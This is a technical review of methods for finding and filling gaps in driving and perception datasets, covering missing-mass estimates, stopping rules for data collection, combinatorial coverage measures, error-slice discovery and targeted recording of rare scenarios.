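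The data contained 23,412 observations but only 616 of the arrangements, or 24.5%. Of those, 163 appeared just once, so the Good-Turing estimate of the missing mass is 163/23,412, or 0.7%. The missing mass is small even though most arrangements are missing, because most of the missing ones involve five or six vehicles close around the car, which is rare. Some may never occur in traffic. The 0.7% estimate is probably too low because successive observations from one drive are related.

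Celin mainly aimed to estimate how many kinds of arrangement exist, using formulas that biologists developed for counting animal species, but this proved much harder. Three formulas put the total at 1,182, 1,812 and 4,494, which would make the data between 13.5% and 51% complete. When arrangements were limited to at most three vehicles, the data already held 294 of the 299 possible ones, and the same formulas gave totals between 295 and 307. The formulas worked well only when few kinds were left to find. Developers have a good reason to estimate the probability of meeting a new kind, because very rare kinds can add a lot to the total but hardly anything to that probability.

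The completeness percentage also depends on the weight given to each kind of arrangement. When Celin gave arrangements with up to three vehicles twice the weight of the others, completeness rose from 24.5% to 32.4% on the same data.

### When to stop collecting

*Did We Test All Scenarios for Automated and Autonomous Driving Systems?* (Hauer, Schmidt and colleagues, 2019) treats the question of how much driving would be enough to encounter every scenario as a coupon collector's problem. This is like working out how many packets of football stickers a child must buy to fill an album.

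One method is to count how often each known scenario type occurs in the recorded driving, add one hypothetical type with a small probability that the developer chooses, and scale the other probabilities down so that the total is still one. A computer draws scenarios at random until every type has turned up, and repeats this many times to find the number of draws that would reveal every type with, say, 99% probability. If the developer has recorded more scenarios than that and the hypothetical type has not appeared, collection can stop.

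| Driving task | Known types | Scenarios recorded | Probability of the unseen type | Scenarios needed | Stop? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | 45 | 50,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 46,561 | Yes |
| Highway | 45 | 50,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 512,982 | No |
| City | 30, half of them very rare | 50,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 63,862 | No |

The highway figures depend almost entirely on the probability chosen for the unseen type. The chance of missing a type with probability p in n independent draws is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 1% when n is about 4.6/p. This gives 46,000 draws for the first row and about 460,000 for the second. The second figure is somewhat lower than the simulation's but leads to the same conclusion. The city needs more driving because about 15 of its known types are nearly as rare as the hypothetical unseen type, and the simulation continues until all of them have appeared.

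Hauer and colleagues conclude from the first row that, with 99% probability, no new type as common as 1 in 10,000 exists. This overstates the result, which is that 50,000 scenarios would have revealed such a type with at least 99% probability if it existed. They also invented both distributions in the table, although the city one extends a distribution based on real data from the U.S. Department of Transportation.

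The developer's choice of probability threshold matters more than the simulation, and Hauer and colleagues admit that it is difficult to make in advance. If a car meets 100 scenarios an hour, it meets a scenario type with a probability of 1 in 10,000 once every 100 hours. A fleet of 1,000 cars would meet it ten times an hour, so a fleet operator might consider that threshold too lenient. The test also assumes that the samples are independent and come from the right places. Hauer and colleagues warn that more driving in the flatlands is unlikely to reveal mountain scenarios.

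A simpler test is to plot the number of different scenarios found against the amount of data and see whether the curve flattens. Glasmacher and colleagues found that it did in the inD dataset, both for types of base scenario and for measured values such as a road user's starting speed. But a curve based on four junctions without a tram line would flatten even if a fifth junction had one. They say a developer needs the probabilities of the scenarios and a required level of confidence to judge whether a curve is flat enough, which have to come from the wider safety argument.

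By 2019, De Gelder and colleagues at TNO had studied whether field data contain enough examples of single activities, such as braking. In *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database* (2024), they applied the two measures mentioned earlier to more than 200,000 scenarios in ten categories. One measures how well the data cover the ODD, and the other measures how well the catalogue covers the driving. Using both guards against mistaking a flat saturation curve for evidence of completeness, since a curve drawn from a poor catalogue flattens early.

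### Software that tags recorded drives

All of these counts need a label for every clip, and labelling by hand is slow. In *SCOUT*, Yildiz, Thornton and colleagues (2025) put manual labelling at 10 to 15 minutes per scene. At ten minutes each, their 90,000 scenes would take 15,000 hours. Their tool, also called SCOUT, takes 7.3 seconds per scene, or about 180 hours for the whole set.

SCOUT reports which of 68 types of conflict occur in a scene, such as a rear-end near-collision or a vehicle turning across another's path. The types come from SHRP2, a large American study of everyday driving. The scenes last 5 to 15 seconds and come from a fleet of autonomous vehicles.

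To train SCOUT, Yildiz and colleagues first labelled 10,000 scenes with a mostly automated program that used expert-written rules. They treat these labels as the human standard. They fine-tuned Gemma-3-12B, a model that handles both images and text, on 8,000 of these scenes and used it to label the remaining 80,000. They then trained the much smaller SCOUT to reproduce Gemma's labels from features that the car's perception software had already computed.

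On the 2,000 scenes held back for testing, the larger model had an average F1 score of 0.84 and SCOUT had 0.80. The F1 score combines precision (the share of tags that are right) and recall (the share of real instances that get a tag), and a perfect score is 1. SCOUT did worst on conflicts with turning vehicles, where it found 72% of the real instances.

These scores measure agreement with the rule-based program, so SCOUT may also have learned that program's mistakes. The paper gives accuracy for four broad groups of conflicts, which doesn't show how well SCOUT recognises the rarest types, the ones that matter most in a search for missing scenarios.

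A tagger's errors can also hide a gap. If one type of conflict never occurs in the 90,000 scenes, but the software wrongly reports it in one scene per thousand, the developer will see about 90 false examples. A person can easily check for such errors by watching the few dozen clips under each rare tag. Failing to tag a scenario that is present does less harm, because a developer who wrongly believes that it is missing will merely collect more of it. A developer should also check clips that are the only example of their kind before using the Good-Turing estimate, since every wrong tag that creates a new kind adds one to f₁.

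SCOUT covers only part of the problem. Its 68 types describe how vehicles come into conflict and don't include darkness or snow. The fleet's software also extracts scenes from longer recordings only when the sensors register something interesting, such as hard braking. If the car drove past something without reacting when it should have, there may be no scene to tag.

OASISS (ODD-based AI Safety in Autonomous Systems) checks a wider range of conditions. The University of Warwick developed it with Wayve, a British self-driving company, and presented it to a United Nations working party on vehicle regulation. According to the University of Warwick's *Driving AI with the first quantifiable safety framework* (2025), it first checks completeness, meaning whether the training and test scenarios cover both the ODD and the conditions the car is likely to encounter. It then checks whether those conditions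 are as frequent in the scenarios as they are where the car will be deployed, including, for example, how rainfall varies over time. Finally, the developer can argue that a remaining gap is acceptable.

The university's example is a car that isn't designed for snow but will operate in London, where it occasionally snows. OASISS still checks the data for snow, because the car needs to respond safely when snow starts to fall. This is stricter than the earlier definition of missing mass, which counts only conditions inside the ODD. The stricter check seems right for a car that may already be on the road when the weather changes.

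MATT3R, a company that sells driving data, describes the completeness score as a yes-or-no check at three levels: the scenario, the values within it, and "micro-parameters" such as how reflective a pedestrian's clothing is. The second and third levels concern elements more than scenarios. The university's announcement doesn't include the name of a data set or an accuracy figure. OASISS can be no more accurate than the scenario descriptions it scores, so if a tagger has mistaken sleet for rain, OASISS will count it as rain.

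### The heavy-tail objection

Philip Koopman, who works on autonomous vehicle safety at Carnegie Mellon University, has raised a more basic objection to finding missing scenarios by driving. If rare scenarios are numerous enough, a fleet will keep finding new ones, and dealing with each as it appears will hardly reduce the chance of meeting another. Statisticians call such a distribution heavy-tailed.

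Suppose unusual scenarios make up 1% of what a car encounters. That 1% could consist of ten scenarios, each with a probability of 1 in 1,000, or 100,000 scenarios, each with a probability of 1 in 10 million. The table shows how much of the 1% would still be missing in each case after a developer had collected different numbers of independent clips.

| Clips collected | Ten unusual scenarios | 100,000 unusual scenarios |
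|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.37% | 1.00% |
| 10,000 | Less than 0.0001% | 0.999% |
| 1,000,000 | Practically zero | 0.905% |

In the second world, the first 10,000 clips reveal about 100 new scenarios, and the next 10,000 reveal about 100 more. The developer can add them all to the training data and still face almost the same risk of encountering a new scenario.

In the second world, the Good-Turing estimate and the test by Hauer and colleagues could both show a developer that the tail is heavy, but neither would make it lighter. About 100 of the first 10,000 clips would be the only example of their kind, so the Good-Turing estimate would correctly be about 1% and stay there as collection continued. Hauer and colleagues' test would keep requiring more data, because each new rare type raises the number of scenarios needed.

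100,000 scenarios don't necessarily require 100,000 different skills. A sofa, a ladder and a fallen tree are different obstacles, but a car that has learned to stop for anything in its path may handle all three. The distribution of situations that make the model fail could therefore have a much lighter tail than the distribution of situations that people would describe differently. However, Hauer and colleagues mention the kangaroo as an example of how a single new object can turn a familiar scene into a challenge for the system. Developers therefore have to test the model to find out whether it handles a group of rare cases as a single case.

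Developers can also add rare scenarios by imagining them, such as a sofa on a motorway, without waiting for their cars to encounter them. This works for scenarios that are easy to imagine, but if the tail contains 100,000 kinds of scenario, no team will list most of them.

Koopman's objection seems right about data collection on its own, but it is still unclear how heavy the tail of real driving is. Hauer and colleagues used mostly invented distributions, and Celin studied a single route. In Celin's data, the number of arrangements seen only once was still rising at the end. A heavy tail would produce this, but it also happens early in any collection.

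The amount of data also limits the estimate. With 10,000 clips, the smallest estimate above zero is 1 in 10,000, and serious crashes are far rarer than that. Hauer and colleagues cite a calculation that a car would need to drive 6.61 billion kilometres on German motorways to encounter at least one scenario of the kind that ends in a fatal accident. Ordinary data collection won't reveal that scenarios this rare are missing.

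### Conditions outside the catalogue

The Good-Turing estimate doesn't need a finished list of scenarios, but it does need a rule for telling one kind from another, and it can't reveal missing kinds that the rule doesn't distinguish. If the rule is based on an ODD that doesn't mention smoke, a clip of a smoky afternoon counts as one more dry daytime drive and adds nothing to f₁, so the estimate is the same whether or not the data contain smoke.

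The other methods have the same limit. SCOUT can only output its 68 types, and OASISS checks only for listed conditions. The rules by Glasmacher and colleagues can reveal a gap in the catalogue when no rule applies to a stretch of recording. But when a car follows another through smoke, a rule for following still applies, so the method does not flag the smoke.

Annotators can catch some of these cases if the developer asks them to note anything that the categories don't describe. The developer could then add conditions that recur in the notes to the catalogue. Software that groups recordings by similarity, without using the catalogue's categories, might also put the smoky clips together, although Hauer and colleagues caution that such groups may not match situations a person would recognise.

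Both approaches depend on a sensor having recorded the condition. If no car has recorded smoke and nobody has listed it, smoke adds nothing to any count or estimate, even if the cars will often drive through it.

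## How can missing elements be found inside covered scenarios?

A data set can contain every scenario in a catalogue and still have no cyclists at night. If someone has listed the elements, a program can find gaps like this by counting how often each combination appears. Elements that nobody listed are harder to find, and developers usually look for them in the model's mistakes or in the images themselves.

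### The stop-sign table

The stop-sign detector that Paterson and colleagues use as their example has a list short enough to work through by hand.

| Feature | Values |
|---|---|
| Rain | none, low, medium, high |
| Fog | none, low, medium, high |
| Glare angle | none, 0°, 30°, 60° |
| Ambient light | normal, bright, dark |
| Part of the sign hidden | none, 10%, 50% |
| Damage to the sign | none, minor, severe |

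The table has 21 single values, 183 pairs of values from different features, and the 1,728 full combinations calculated earlier. Rain and fog, for example, have four values each, so they give 4 × 4 = 16 of the pairs.

Four images can show all 21 values, because no feature has more than four. But each image contains only 15 pairs of values, one for each pair of the six features, so four images can show at most 60 of the 183 possible pairs.

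| Values considered together | Possible combinations | Most that four images can show | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21 | 21 | 100% |
| 2 | 183 | 60 | 33% |
| 3 | 847 | 80 | 9% |
| 6 | 1,728 | 4 | 0.2% |

A large data set can contain many examples of two conditions but none of them together. For example, it may have plenty of images taken in the dark and 5,000 images of heavy rain, but if all the rain images were taken on bright afternoons, it has no images of heavy rain in the dark. Counting each condition separately would not reveal this gap.

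Under DR5, the data requirement for completeness in this example, the dataset must include samples of "each viable combination" of the features. Paterson and colleagues don't define "viable", but it presumably means a combination that the car could encounter. If the developers take glare to mean only low sun, glare in the dark is impossible, and excluding it removes only three of the 183 pairs but 432 of the 1,728 full combinations. If they also count glare from oncoming headlights, all 432 must stay. A quarter of the full combinations can therefore depend on how developers define glare, so they should record each exclusion and the reason for it.

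The developers in the example check the data with a table that has a row for each image and a column for each value, ticking the values that each image shows. They find too few images with heavy rain and fill the gap with synthetic images, made by adding rain to existing ones. This addresses a shortage of a single value, but doesn't necessarily satisfy DR5. If they add rain only to bright scenes, heavy rain in the dark will still be missing. They could find this gap in the same table, but only by counting the rows with ticks for both heavy rain and darkness, rather than adding up each column.

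Paterson and colleagues do consider particular combinations when they choose verification data. On expert advice, they add cases that are hard for human drivers or for earlier automated systems, such as a partly hidden sign in fog and low light. AMLAS requires verification data to be challenging and realistic, but not complete.

### Counting combinations

Software testers already had a measure for this. They found that interactions among a small number of components cause nearly all software failures, so a test suite that includes every pair or triple of input values can find most faults without trying everything. Combinatorial coverage is the share of possible combinations of t values that a data set D contains:

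CCₜ(D) = |Dₜ| / |Uₜ|

Here Dₜ is the set of t-way combinations in the data, Uₜ is the set of all valid ones, and the bars mean the number of items in a set. For the four images above, CC₁ is 100% and CC₂ is at most 33%.

The measure requires someone to decide which combinations are valid. Lanus, Freeman and colleagues (2021) defined an alternative that compares two data sets with each other. If O is a sample of data from operation, the set difference is the share of its combinations that the training data lack:

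SDCCₜ(O, D) = |Oₜ \ Dₜ| / |Oₜ|

The backslash means "in the first set but not in the second". If a month of pilot driving contains 150 different pairs, and 12 of them never occur in the training data, the set difference is 12/150, or 8%. The developer also gets a list of the 12 missing pairs, which are known to be viable because the car encountered them. But this method can't reveal a pair that the pilot drives also missed.

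One test of these measures used satellite images from California, which a model had to sort into those with and without an aeroplane. *Measurements to Improve AI/ML Training Data Sets*, by Kuhn, Raunak and colleagues, reports that a model trained on 21,151 images lost accuracy on a second set of 10,849, but a model trained on the smaller set lost none on the larger one. According to slides by Lanus, Lee and Freeman (2024), *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing*, the smaller set, from the north of the state, contained 98% of the combinations in the larger southern set, which contained only 88% of those in the northern one. The model trained on fewer images had therefore been trained on a larger share of the combinations in its test set. This fits the idea behind the measure, but it is a single pair of data sets, and the explanation came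 after the result.

Cody, Lanus and colleagues (2022), in the earlier paper of the same title, ran a more controlled test by training a network on upright handwritten digits and testing it on rotated ones. They described each image by four factors: the digit, whether it has a closed loop, how dense the ink is, and which of 25 regions the image falls into when a separate network compresses it. For each rotation angle, they compared images whose pairs of factor values all occurred in the training data with images that had at least one new pair.

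| Rotation | Accuracy with no new pair | Accuracy with at least one new pair |
|---|---|---|
| 15° | 96% | 81% |
| 30° | 76% | 51% |
| 60° | 31% | 10% |

At every angle, the network did worse on images with a pair missing from the training data. The list of missing pairs is probably more useful than the set difference expressed as a percentage. Between 15 and 90 degrees, overall accuracy fell from 95% to 17%, but the share of test pairs absent from training varied between 5% and 10% without a clear trend. The share of training pairs absent from the test images rose steadily from 4% to 28%, but a developer looking for gaps in training data would have no reason to calculate it.

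When Cody and colleagues left the compressed region out of their factors, coverage no longer correlated with error, because the other factors hardly change when a digit rotates. The coverage figure for a table of road scenes will be just as uninformative if the table leaves out the factors that make the scenes hard.

Experiments can help a developer choose the factors. Lanus, Lee and Freeman systematically left values of particular factors out of training on RarePlanes, another collection of aircraft images. The effect on the F1 score was statistically significant for the type of landscape, the hour of day and the image resolution, but not for the satellite's viewing angle or the season.

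### The most general gap

A list of missing combinations can be too long to read. If the stop-sign data had no heavy rain in the dark, 144 full combinations would be missing, and a report listing each one would make it hard to see that they all involve heavy rain in the dark. Asudeh, Jin and Jagadish (2018), in *Assessing and Remedying Coverage for a Given Dataset*, search for the most general gaps instead.

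A pattern is a row with one place for each feature, and each place holds either a value or X, which stands for any value. For example, heavy rain in the dark is (high, X, X, dark, X, X). The coverage of a pattern P, written cov(P), is the number of examples that match it. P is uncovered if cov(P) < τ, where τ is a threshold the developer chooses.

A parent of P is the same pattern with one value changed to X. P is a maximal uncovered pattern if P is uncovered and all its parents are covered. For example, heavy rain in the dark has two parents: heavy rain in any light, and darkness in any rain. If the data contain enough of each parent but not enough heavy rain in the dark, the search reports only that combination and omits the 399 more specific patterns within it.

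Asudeh and colleagues applied the search to COMPAS, a set of records about 6,889 people in the American criminal justice system, using sex, age group, race and marital status. With a threshold of ten, every value of each attribute was covered on its own, but the search still found 65 maximal uncovered patterns, including 19 pairs of values. One pair was Hispanic and widowed. The data included only two such people, both of whom had offended several times, so a model could easily learn to predict that all widowed Hispanic people will reoffend.

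To test whether a gap like this affects predictions, they trained a classifier without any of the 100 Hispanic women in the data, then tested it on 20 of them. It was right less than half the time, compared with 76% on a random test set. As they added Hispanic women to the training data in steps of 20, accuracy on the group rose, with slower gains after around 40 examples, while overall accuracy stayed at 76%. The test group is small enough that each person changes its score by five percentage points, but the unchanged overall accuracy shows how easily a developer could miss the problem.

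Asudeh and colleagues prove that no algorithm can guarantee to list all of these patterns in polynomial time, because their number can grow exponentially with the number of features. In practice, their programs handled 17 features and a million rows in under two minutes. For data with tens of features, they suggest checking only single values and pairs of values, where the broadest gaps are.

A person still has to decide which gaps matter. For COMPAS, the researchers excluded anyone under 20 who wasn't single. That seems a reasonable way to save effort, but some teenagers are married, so an expert's idea of what is realistic can hide a small group.

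### Two million rows and an intruder in level flight

Physical laws can sometimes rule out combinations more reliably than opinion can. A German Aerospace Center study, *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems*, applies them to VerticalCAS, a system under development that advises pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft, the intruder, comes too close. The study measures how much of the ODD a set of executed simulation scenarios covers. The same calculation would work for training data, which the study doesn't examine.

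The researchers divide each variable into ranges, called bins.

| Variable | Bins at first | Bins after simplification |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in altitude | 100 | 100 |
| Own vertical speed | 32 | 32 |
| Intruder's vertical speed | 32 | 1 |
| Time to closest approach | 60 | 60 |
| Previous advice to the pilot | 9 | 1 |
| **Combinations** | **55,296,000** | **192,000** |

They then remove combinations that they consider harmless. If the aircraft are far apart in altitude and will pass each other in a few seconds, neither can climb or descend fast enough to cause a near-collision. With a maximum vertical speed of 3,200 feet per minute, the largest altitude difference that still matters at τ seconds before closest approach is

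h(τ) = min(1,500, 100 + 53.3τ) feet

At 10 seconds this is 633 feet, and from about 26 seconds the full 1,500-foot range matters. They also remove cases where the aircraft are already moving apart vertically. Together, the two rules leave 76,416 combinations.

The 1.97 million rows in the scenario database cover only 6,455 of the 192,000 combinations, or 3.36%. They cover 2,001 of the 76,416 combinations that remain after the two rules are applied, or 2.62%. Coverage fell because more than two thirds of the covered combinations were removed as harmless. The low figures are expected because nobody designed the scenarios for coverage. The method produces a list of missing combinations that engineers can turn into new scenarios.

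The more serious gap, which neither percentage reflects, is that no scenario includes a climbing or descending intruder. The study's own ODD allows the intruder to climb or descend at up to 3,200 feet per minute, but it flies level in all the scenarios, so the researchers gave its vertical speed a single bin. Engineers could therefore add scenarios until coverage reached 100% and still have none with a climbing or descending intruder. With the original 32 bins for the intruder's vertical speed, the 192,000 combinations would become 6,144,000, and the same scenarios would cover about 0.1% of them.

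The simplification also affects the rule about aircraft moving apart. Suppose an aircraft is 500 feet below an intruder and descending at 500 feet per minute. The gap grows if the intruder is level, but shrinks by 1,500 feet every minute if the intruder is descending at 2,000 feet per minute. The rule would still remove the second case as harmless. The study explains how to adjust its altitude limit for an intruder that manoeuvres, and the rule about diverging aircraft needs a similar change.

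Developers can avoid this problem by defining the bins from the ODD before they look at the data. If they merge bins because the data don't vary, they hide the gaps that the measure is meant to detect.

### A missing label for fog

A table can also omit a condition altogether. In *Towards Defect-based Testing for Safety-critical ML Components*, Sahu and Carlan (2024) trained a model to mark railway tracks in images taken from trains and trams. Of 714 pairs of labels, such as "human" and "rail track", 712 (99.7%) occurred in their data. But the test images showed only sunny, rainy or cloudy weather, and there was no label for fog. After Sahu and Carlan added synthetic fog to every test image, the model's average overlap with the correct regions (mean intersection over union) fell from 57.68% to 43.87%.

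Their other case study concerns a component that recognises stop signs. Their German traffic-sign images did not cover snow. The component missed 3.33% of stop signs in the original images and 32.6% after they added synthetic snow.

Both studies examine test data, and neither proves that a gap in the training data caused the errors. Fog and snow hide things, so a model trained on foggy and snowy images might also have done worse. To separate the two explanations, Sahu and Carlan would have had to train a second model with those conditions included. But the railway study shows that a score of 99.7% is weak evidence of how a model will perform in conditions outside the list.

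### Grouping a model's errors

A model's mistakes may reveal a missing element, such as fog, even if nobody thought to look for it. A developer can collect the images the model gets wrong and look for something many of them share. Researchers call a group of similar examples with a high error rate an error slice, and several programs now search for error slices automatically.

*HiBug2* (2025) divides the methods into two families. "Slice-then-tag" methods first group failures that a neural network represents similarly, then use a person or a captioning model to describe what each group has in common. These methods can find something nobody listed, but the groups may be hard to describe. "Tag-then-slice" methods first label every image with attributes such as "night" or "wet road", then search for combinations with many errors. Their results are easier to read, but they can find only what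 the tags describe.

*Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions* (Gannamaneni, Rao and colleagues, 2025) takes its tags from an ODD. CLIP, an image-and-text model, tags each pedestrian by properties such as age, clothing colour and blur. A search program then ranks single tags and pairs of tags by the tested vision model's error rate and the number of examples.

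CLIP makes mistakes, and these hide weak groups by mixing them with others. Let a be the true error rate for people with some attribute and b the rate for everyone else. If a share p₁ of the people tagged with the attribute really have it, and a share p₀ of the untagged people really lack it, the error rates that the developer observes are

tagged: e₁ = p₁a + (1 − p₁)b

untagged: e₀ = (1 − p₀)a + p₀b

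Solving for a gives

a = (p₀e₁ − (1 − p₁)e₀) / (p₁ + p₀ − 1)

For example, if p₁ is 0.8, p₀ is 0.9, and the observed error rates are 30% and 10%, the true rate for people with the attribute is about 36%. The formula assumes that the tagger's mistakes are independent of the tested model's mistakes. Gannamaneni and colleagues found that this isn't always true. A dark, blurry image could easily cause both to make mistakes.

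They tested the correction on a large set of celebrity portraits that already had reliable labels. A standard image classifier often failed to detect people wearing hats. For women in hats, the observed error rate was 38%, well below the true rate of 69%. The correction raised the estimate to 61%.

The same method found weak groups in three models for road and rail scenes. One was a detector tested on BDD100K, a large American driving dataset. Its worst group made up 14% of the pedestrians and had a corrected error rate of 22%, compared with about 6% overall. The descriptions of weak groups repeatedly included partial occlusion, skin colour and clothing colour for two of the models, and age for the third. These results exclude pedestrians who appear small in the image, because neither CLIP nor a person can reliably tag them. Some of these pedestrians will be far away, but others appear small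 because something hides most of their body, and those pedestrians could be in danger.

Poor performance on a group does not always mean that an element is missing from the training data. The model may do badly on hidden pedestrians because the training data contain too few of them, or because they are hard to see. To find out which, the developer has to count the hidden pedestrians in the training data.

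The method also can't find a missing element if the test data lack it too, as they usually do when the test and training images come from the same drives. Gannamaneni and colleagues acknowledge this limit, and add that their method can't find a weakness along a dimension that isn't in the ODD.

### Descriptions instead of tags

Some elements are difficult to express as tags. "Bicycle" and "partly hidden" don't say what hides the bicycle. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *GH-ESD*, use full descriptions instead, such as "bicycle partially occluded by a person". Their method, developed at Apple, works in four steps:

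1. A language model suggests situations that might cause errors, such as a bicycle lying on the ground.
2. A vision-language model, which takes both images and text, describes parts of a sample of the images. The language model turns recurring details into further suggestions.
3. The vision-language model scores how well each object fits each suggestion, from 0 to 1, using the relative strength of its "yes" and "no" answers.
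4. The program keeps a suggestion if the tested model's errors increase as the score increases.

The last step guards against a vision-language model reporting things that aren't there. If its scores were meaningless, they would be unlikely to correlate with another model's errors.

Zhang and colleagues tested the method on more than 12,000 images for which three experts had defined 21 kinds of detection failure. Annotators spent 1,500 hours matching errors to the definitions for this and a related task. On average, 73% of the ten objects that the method ranked highest for each kind of failure belonged to that kind, compared with 63% for HiBug2. The method's 102 suggested descriptions matched 90% of the experts' kinds of failure, while HiBug2's 3,666 combinations of tags matched 71%.

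Suggestions from the language model's general knowledge scored 62% on their own, while those drawn from the images scored 21%. This is encouraging for a developer who wants to find elements that nobody tabulated, because a language model can propose things that are absent from the data. But such suggestions are harder to check, and "cars occluded severely by trees" remained unconfirmed because the images contained too few examples. That shortage is itself a gap in the data, so unconfirmed suggestions like this one belong on a list of things to look for.

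Other tools involve people more directly. *VISLIX* (2025) lets an expert explore groups of a detector's errors on screen and search them in ordinary language, and language models write summaries. *CB-SLICE* (2026) argues against using a separate model to explain errors, because the explanation may have little to do with how the tested model reached its answer. It looks for groups of inputs handled poorly by models that predict from concepts a person can name. This ties the explanation more closely to the decision, but developers can't simply apply the method to a detector that works differently.

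### Searching the training images

A developer who suspects a gap can also search the training data directly. After confirming that partly hidden bicycles caused errors, Zhang and colleagues used the same scoring to find such bicycles in the training images of COCO, a widely used photograph collection. A developer could search for "person in a wheelchair at night" the same way, without first labelling wheelchairs.

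A search may find no examples of an element even when the data contains some. Gannamaneni and colleagues checked 60 images for each of CLIP's tags and estimated that CLIP found only 23% of the brightly dressed pedestrians in one data set and 30% in another. If a tagger found 23% of wheelchair users and made its mistakes independently, it would find none 46% of the time in a data set with three, and 7% of the time in a data set with ten. Newer vision-language models should do better than CLIP, but a developer has to measure how many examples each tagger finds for each element. One way is to add a few known examples to the data and see how many the search returns.

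False hits can hide a gap here, as they can when software tags recorded drives, so a person has to look through the images the search returns.

### Auditing labels and empty fields

Every count described so far depends on the labels. Paterson and colleagues set a separate requirement, DR3, that each box contain the whole stop sign, even if something hides part of it. Their developers train the annotators before labelling starts and then check the boxes in a random sample.

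Random checks find common mistakes but often miss rare ones. If 60 randomly chosen labels are all correct, the true error rate could still be nearly 5%, because at that rate about one in 20 samples of this size would contain no mistakes. If one night image in 500 has an unlabelled cyclist, a check of this size would probably miss it.

Looking where a detector and the labels disagree is more efficient. When a detector reports a cyclist and there is no label, either the detector is wrong or the annotator missed someone. A detector trained on other data is better for this, because one trained on the faulty labels learns to ignore the cyclists the annotators missed. If the developer suspects a gap, such as cyclists at night, they can also look through every image that might contain the element.

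Empty fields need a similar check because they can make a combination look rarer than it is. Suppose 12 stop-sign images are labeled "heavy rain" and "dark", and another 40 dark stop-sign images have an empty rain field. The true number for the combination is between 12 and 52. If the threshold is 30, the developer can't tell whether the combination is covered until someone checks those 40 images.

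Asudeh and colleagues keep such cases visible by treating "unknown" as a separate value, as they do for marital status in COMPAS. The search can then show where unknown values are concentrated. If most of the images with an unknown amount of rain are dark, the annotators probably couldn't see the rain, which would make the count for rain at night unreliable. When deciding what data to collect, the researchers exclude combinations with an unknown value, since "unknown" doesn't describe a condition that anyone could look for and record.

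### One example in a cell

The German Aerospace Center study counts a combination as covered when a single scenario falls into it. One scenario shows that somebody tried the combination, but it doesn't show that the system handles it correctly. Sahu and Carlan point out the same weakness in their own measure.

The study compares this with an older model of software faults. In that model, a test reveals a fault only if the program runs the faulty code, the fault corrupts the program's state, and the corruption reaches the output. Covering a combination meets only the first condition.

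One training example of a combination may also be too few to learn from. Ordinary software often fails every time it receives a particular combination, so a tester needs to try it only once. A learned model adjusts gradually to repeated examples, so Lanus, Lee and colleagues (2025) propose measuring how often each combination occurs. In a pilot study with several classical learning algorithms, they found that uneven frequencies sometimes lowered performance and sometimes raised it, and that adding more data didn't always undo the effect. Badorf, Durso and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable Validation and Feature Reduction in Machine Learning*, also work with the frequencies of combinations and consider the approach promising for building data sets. There seems to be no general rule yet for how many examples are enough. The figure of about 30 that Asudeh and colleagues cite comes from statistics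 and survey practice, not from experiments with road images.

The number of examples needed per cell is clearer for test data. To show with 95% confidence that a model fails in fewer than 5% of the cases in a cell, a tester needs 59 independent examples with no failures. The 16 pairs of rain and fog would therefore need at least 944 images, and all 1,728 combinations would need at least 101,952. This is a good reason to require coverage of every pair, but of larger combinations only where experts expect problems.

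### Equal weight for every cell

Coverage counts a partly hidden, badly damaged sign in heavy rain, thick fog and darkness as one combination, just as it counts an undamaged sign on a clear day. A developer trying to raise the percentage may therefore spend most of the budget on conditions that rarely occur. Cody and colleagues set out to answer critics of combinatorial coverage, who argue that dividing inputs into bins creates a space in which natural inputs are sparse, so most combinations of bins may correspond to nothing in the real world.

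The German Aerospace Center study acknowledges that equal weights can direct effort towards improbable regions. It proposes filtering out very unlikely combinations if the certification authority agrees, which is necessary because EASA asks for coverage of the whole ODD. Weighting by probability alone isn't safe, because it would put wheelchair users near the bottom. Ranking the missing combinations by risk makes more sense, as in the earlier table of three gaps. Equal weights are still a useful check on that ranking, because they don't depend on guesses about what is rare.

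### What the network represents internally

A table describes the world in terms that people find natural, but a neural network may divide it up differently. According to the German Aerospace Center study, inputs that differ in meaning can be close together inside the network, while similar inputs can be far apart. For example, a white van against snow and a white van against a dark wall could share a cell in a table, even though a detector represents them very differently. The data might then include examples for that cell but lack the case that the network handles poorly.

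One response is to measure coverage inside a network. The digit experiment partly did this, because its 25 regions came from a network's compressed version of each image. Coverage tracked errors only when Cody and colleagues included those regions, but the regions alone weren't enough. When the researchers counted an image as uncovered just because it shared a region with an uncovered image, the difference in accuracy between covered and uncovered images at 30 degrees shrank from 25 points to 11, and at 75 degrees the uncovered images did slightly better.

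Sahu and Carlan altered images until every pair of neuron activations they tracked in the stop-sign network had occurred. This gave complete coverage of those pairs, but the component missed 98.33% of the stop signs in the altered images. A developer would have to check whether a camera on a road could ever produce such images before treating the result as a gap in the data. The developer also couldn't work out what to photograph from a missing pair of activations, as they could from a missing pair in the stop-sign table.

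The two kinds of coverage therefore work best together. The table lists the data to collect, and the network's internal representation can show which cells are too broad. If the images in one cell form several distant groups in that representation, and the model often fails on one group, the table probably needs another column.

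## How can the gaps be filled or guarded against?

A developer who finds a gap can fill it with recorded or artificial examples, keep the system away from the missing cases, or add a safeguard that reacts when one occurs. Keeping the system away works mainly for missing scenarios, because an operator can't control which other road users appear within a covered one.

### Recording the missing cases

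Ordinary fleet driving fills most gaps slowly. Abbaspour and colleagues treat targeted collection as a sequential decision problem. The developer lists the unmet data requirements and chooses drives that cover as many of them as possible in the fewest kilometres. For example, one wet evening near a railway station could supply rain, darkness and cyclists at once. After each drive, the developer updates the list and plans the next drive.

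In the earlier toy example, cyclists appear in 5% of cases on night streets, and night streets make up 28% of all cases. To collect 500 clips of cyclists on night streets, a car driving at all hours would have to record about 35,700 clips, but a car driving only on night streets would need 10,000. Choosing the hour doesn't help with wheelchair users, who appear in 0.1% of cases both by day and by night. Collecting 500 clips of them would require recording about half a million.

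Staging such scenes is faster. *DriveOSS* (Yan, Bhanderi and colleagues, 2026) describes a collection of real driving scenes with objects that a model hasn't been trained on, such as ladders, office chairs and shopping carts. The researchers placed some of the objects on or beside the road and came across others by chance. The 33 recorded sequences contain more than 1.5 million labelled lidar points on unknown objects and cover clear and cloudy weather, night, rain and snow. The researchers use these scenes only for validation and testing, but a developer could stage training scenes the same way. The main risk is repetition, since a hundred clips of the same two volunteers in wheelchairs contain little variety.

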